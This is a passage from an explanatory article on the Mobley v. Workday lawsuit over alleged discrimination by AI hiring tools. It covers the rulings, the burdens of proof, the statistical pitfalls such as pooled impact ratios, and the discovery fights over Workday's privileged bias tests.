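US job discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 and let Mobley revise it. Law and the Workplace (2024), an employment law blog, reported that, among other gaps, the complaint did not say whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

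In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held, on the revised complaint, that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because employers cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else. The disparate impact claims about race, age and disability went ahead. The claims of intentional discrimination failed because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. At this stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling settled whom applicants may sue but did not establish how the tools behave.

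On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join a collective action, which each member must opt into. More than 15,000 people have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought common evidence could address the central question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants, even though employers give its recommendations different weight. Workday told KEYT that the ruling was preliminary and based on "allegations, not evidence".

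Several rulings in 2026 kept the claims alive or widened them:

- **Age.** Workday argued that Congress's failed attempts to extend the Age Discrimination in Employment Act to job applicants meant that the act did not cover them. Lin rejected this on 6 March, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- **Sex.** Mobley asked in November 2025 to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, and Lin found good cause for the late change.
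- **Disability.** On 22 June Lin allowed a claim that the tools treat signs such as medical leave as proxies for ill health.
- **Race.** The claims of Black applicants continue. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the June order and the history of the sex claims. None of these rulings weighed evidence of bias. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Bussing, sums up the March order as "not much, carry on".

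In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants without each having to join. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's filings.

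### Workday's defence and its unpublished tests

Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says that its customers decide whom to reject. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a company statement: "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This is a better defense against a claim of disparate treatment than one of disparate impact, because a tool that looks only at qualifications can still reject one group far more often than another.

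Workday also said it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It says in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but it has fought to keep the data, code and results of its tests on one feature, Candidate Skills Match, out of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs say Workday gave 2023 test data for another feature, Spotlight, to an external auditor.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that no group membership data existed for the data it had used to evaluate bias. Outsiders cannot tell what data the tests used. The testers might have inferred people's groups or swapped names on résumés, and each method would support a different conclusion.

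### What the applicants have to prove

Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its needs.

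For the age claims, Supreme Court decisions from 2005 and 2008 require the employer to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The 15,000 older applicants could therefore prove a disparity and still lose to a defence that would fail in a race case.

Even identifying the practice is difficult. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the job; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features with different training data, and that each customer enables and configures them. A rejection within an hour suggests automation, but it could come from an employer's own filter for location or a missing licence. An audit of a single tool is useful here because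 it at least identifies the practice.

### A disparity among actual applicants

The applicants must then show a disparity among people who actually applied. A synthetic audit includes no real applicants, so passing one does not rebut a disparity in real decisions. New York's audits often use real applicants, but they are not required to cover age or disability.

A pooled impact ratio is also weak evidence about any one employer. The pymetrics records showed that pooling can hide a disparity, and it can also create one. In this invented example, older people apply more often to the more selective employer:

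| | Older applicants advanced | Younger applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer 2 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.43 |

Neither employer's tool advances younger applicants at a higher rate, but the pooled ratio suggests a large disparity against older applicants. This problem matters for the proposed classes because they cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers. The plaintiffs need evidence that applies to everyone in the classes, while Workday wants the court to examine each job separately. Comparing applicants within each opening and then combining the results would avoid the error in the table, but the plaintiffs would need detailed records from the employers.

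Sample size is unlikely to be a problem for the case as a whole. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). With samples that large, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so a court would also have to consider how large the gap is.

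A balanced final result does not necessarily excuse an unfair screening stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates did not defeat a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test. By the same reasoning, an employer may still be liable to applicants whom a biased tool rejected, even if recruiters compensate for the bias later in the process. The argument is weaker if the tool only ranks applicants and recruiters can still consider them all.

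### Whether the tool caused the disparity

A disparity at an employer that uses Workday might come from the employer's own criteria, its recruiters or its applicant pool. A paired test can isolate one possible cause. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. An auditor could replace Morehouse with a comparable college that is not historically Black, submit both versions of the résumé and see whether the score changed.

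A lower score for the Morehouse version might also support a claim of disparate treatment, though the plaintiffs would still have to overcome Lin's 2024 ruling on intent. The Morehouse version could instead score higher, as it did with several of the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' own declarations undermine the claim that its features caused the rejections. Applicants reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is good evidence that many of the rejections had other causes, but it does little to show that the features had no effect. People join a lawsuit about rejection after employers have rejected them, so their declarations would include both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection much more likely.

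A better comparison would use all applicants and measure how the gap changed when employers switched a feature on. Suppose employers interviewed 10% of younger and 8% of older applicants before, and 10% and 6% afterwards. Two points of the four-point gap existed already, and the feature might account for the other two. Data from employers that left the feature off could help check whether the gap was widening anyway.

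### Job-relatedness and alternatives

If the plaintiffs prove a disparate impact, the defence will depend on whether the tool measures something the job requires. Workday could argue that Candidate Skills Match does this by design, because it compares applicants with the employer's posting. But postings can include requirements that the job does not need. A validation study would provide stronger evidence by checking, for example, whether people with higher scores later perform better at work. The usual bias audits include no data on job performance. The closest substitute is a test like that of Castleman and colleagues, who checked whether models could pick the better-qualified of two candidates, but they assumed that the job needed the posted requirements.

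To show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, the plaintiffs would have to change the tool and measure the effect. In a race case, they could remove college names from real applications, rescore them, and check whether the gap between racial groups narrowed and the tool still identified well-qualified people. That requires the applications and the ability to query the system, so the tool's owner can run such a test far more easily than an applicant can.

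### What discovery produced

In pretrial discovery, each side can demand relevant material that the other controls, unless a privilege protects it. This can in principle give plaintiffs the row-level production data that outside auditors lack. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that on 29 May 2026 Beeler refused the two requests that would have helped most.

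The first request was for Workday's bias-testing data, code and results. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Lin upheld the decision on 24 June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by lawyers who defend employers, calls the ruling a roadmap for other companies. It also warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it relies on favourable results in court, so Workday cannot easily use its private tests to prove that its tools are fair.

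The same analysis suggests that companies will find it harder to protect audits from disclosure when regulations require them. New York's audits may therefore matter more as a source of evidence than as proof of fairness. A plaintiff could have a better chance of getting the records behind a mandatory audit than those behind a more thorough test that lawyers designed.

The second request was for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Under Workday's standard contract the customers own this data, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work this out and noted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

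Beeler did order Workday to produce its filings to federal employment agencies, because the company uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The filings include EEO-1 reports, which count employees by race and sex but do not count rejected applicants, so the plaintiffs cannot calculate selection rates from them.

In November Workday said that the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include age, and that their expert had neither analysed age nor given an opinion on causation. If that is right, the age claim, which involves the most people, has a serious gap. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation years if they can get the résumés, although people who leave out those years may differ from those who include them.

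Workday also argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective. Applicants can hardly provide that evidence, since they see only a rejection. The employers and Workday are most likely to have records of which features were switched on and which applicants those features scored.

### The executive order and the claims that continue

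On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Both agencies have since retreated from it, and the Justice Department has questioned whether the EEOC's approach to it is constitutional. As recently as 2024, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the law could cover Workday.

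The order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute or bind a judge. Applicants must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to act. Lin approved the age discrimination collective action three weeks after the order and has since allowed further disparate impact claims. The constitutional argument could still affect private cases if the Supreme Court accepted it.

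State claims have their own legal basis. In June Lin held that applicants outside California could sue under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also held that Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

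When the federal agencies withdraw, private plaintiffs lose both political support and help getting evidence. The EEOC can subpoena an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone has filed a lawsuit, whereas Mobley and the other plaintiffs have had to fight for records in court. The EEOC's vote to stop collecting workforce data will also make evidence harder to find, because future plaintiffs may have no new EEO-1 reports to request.
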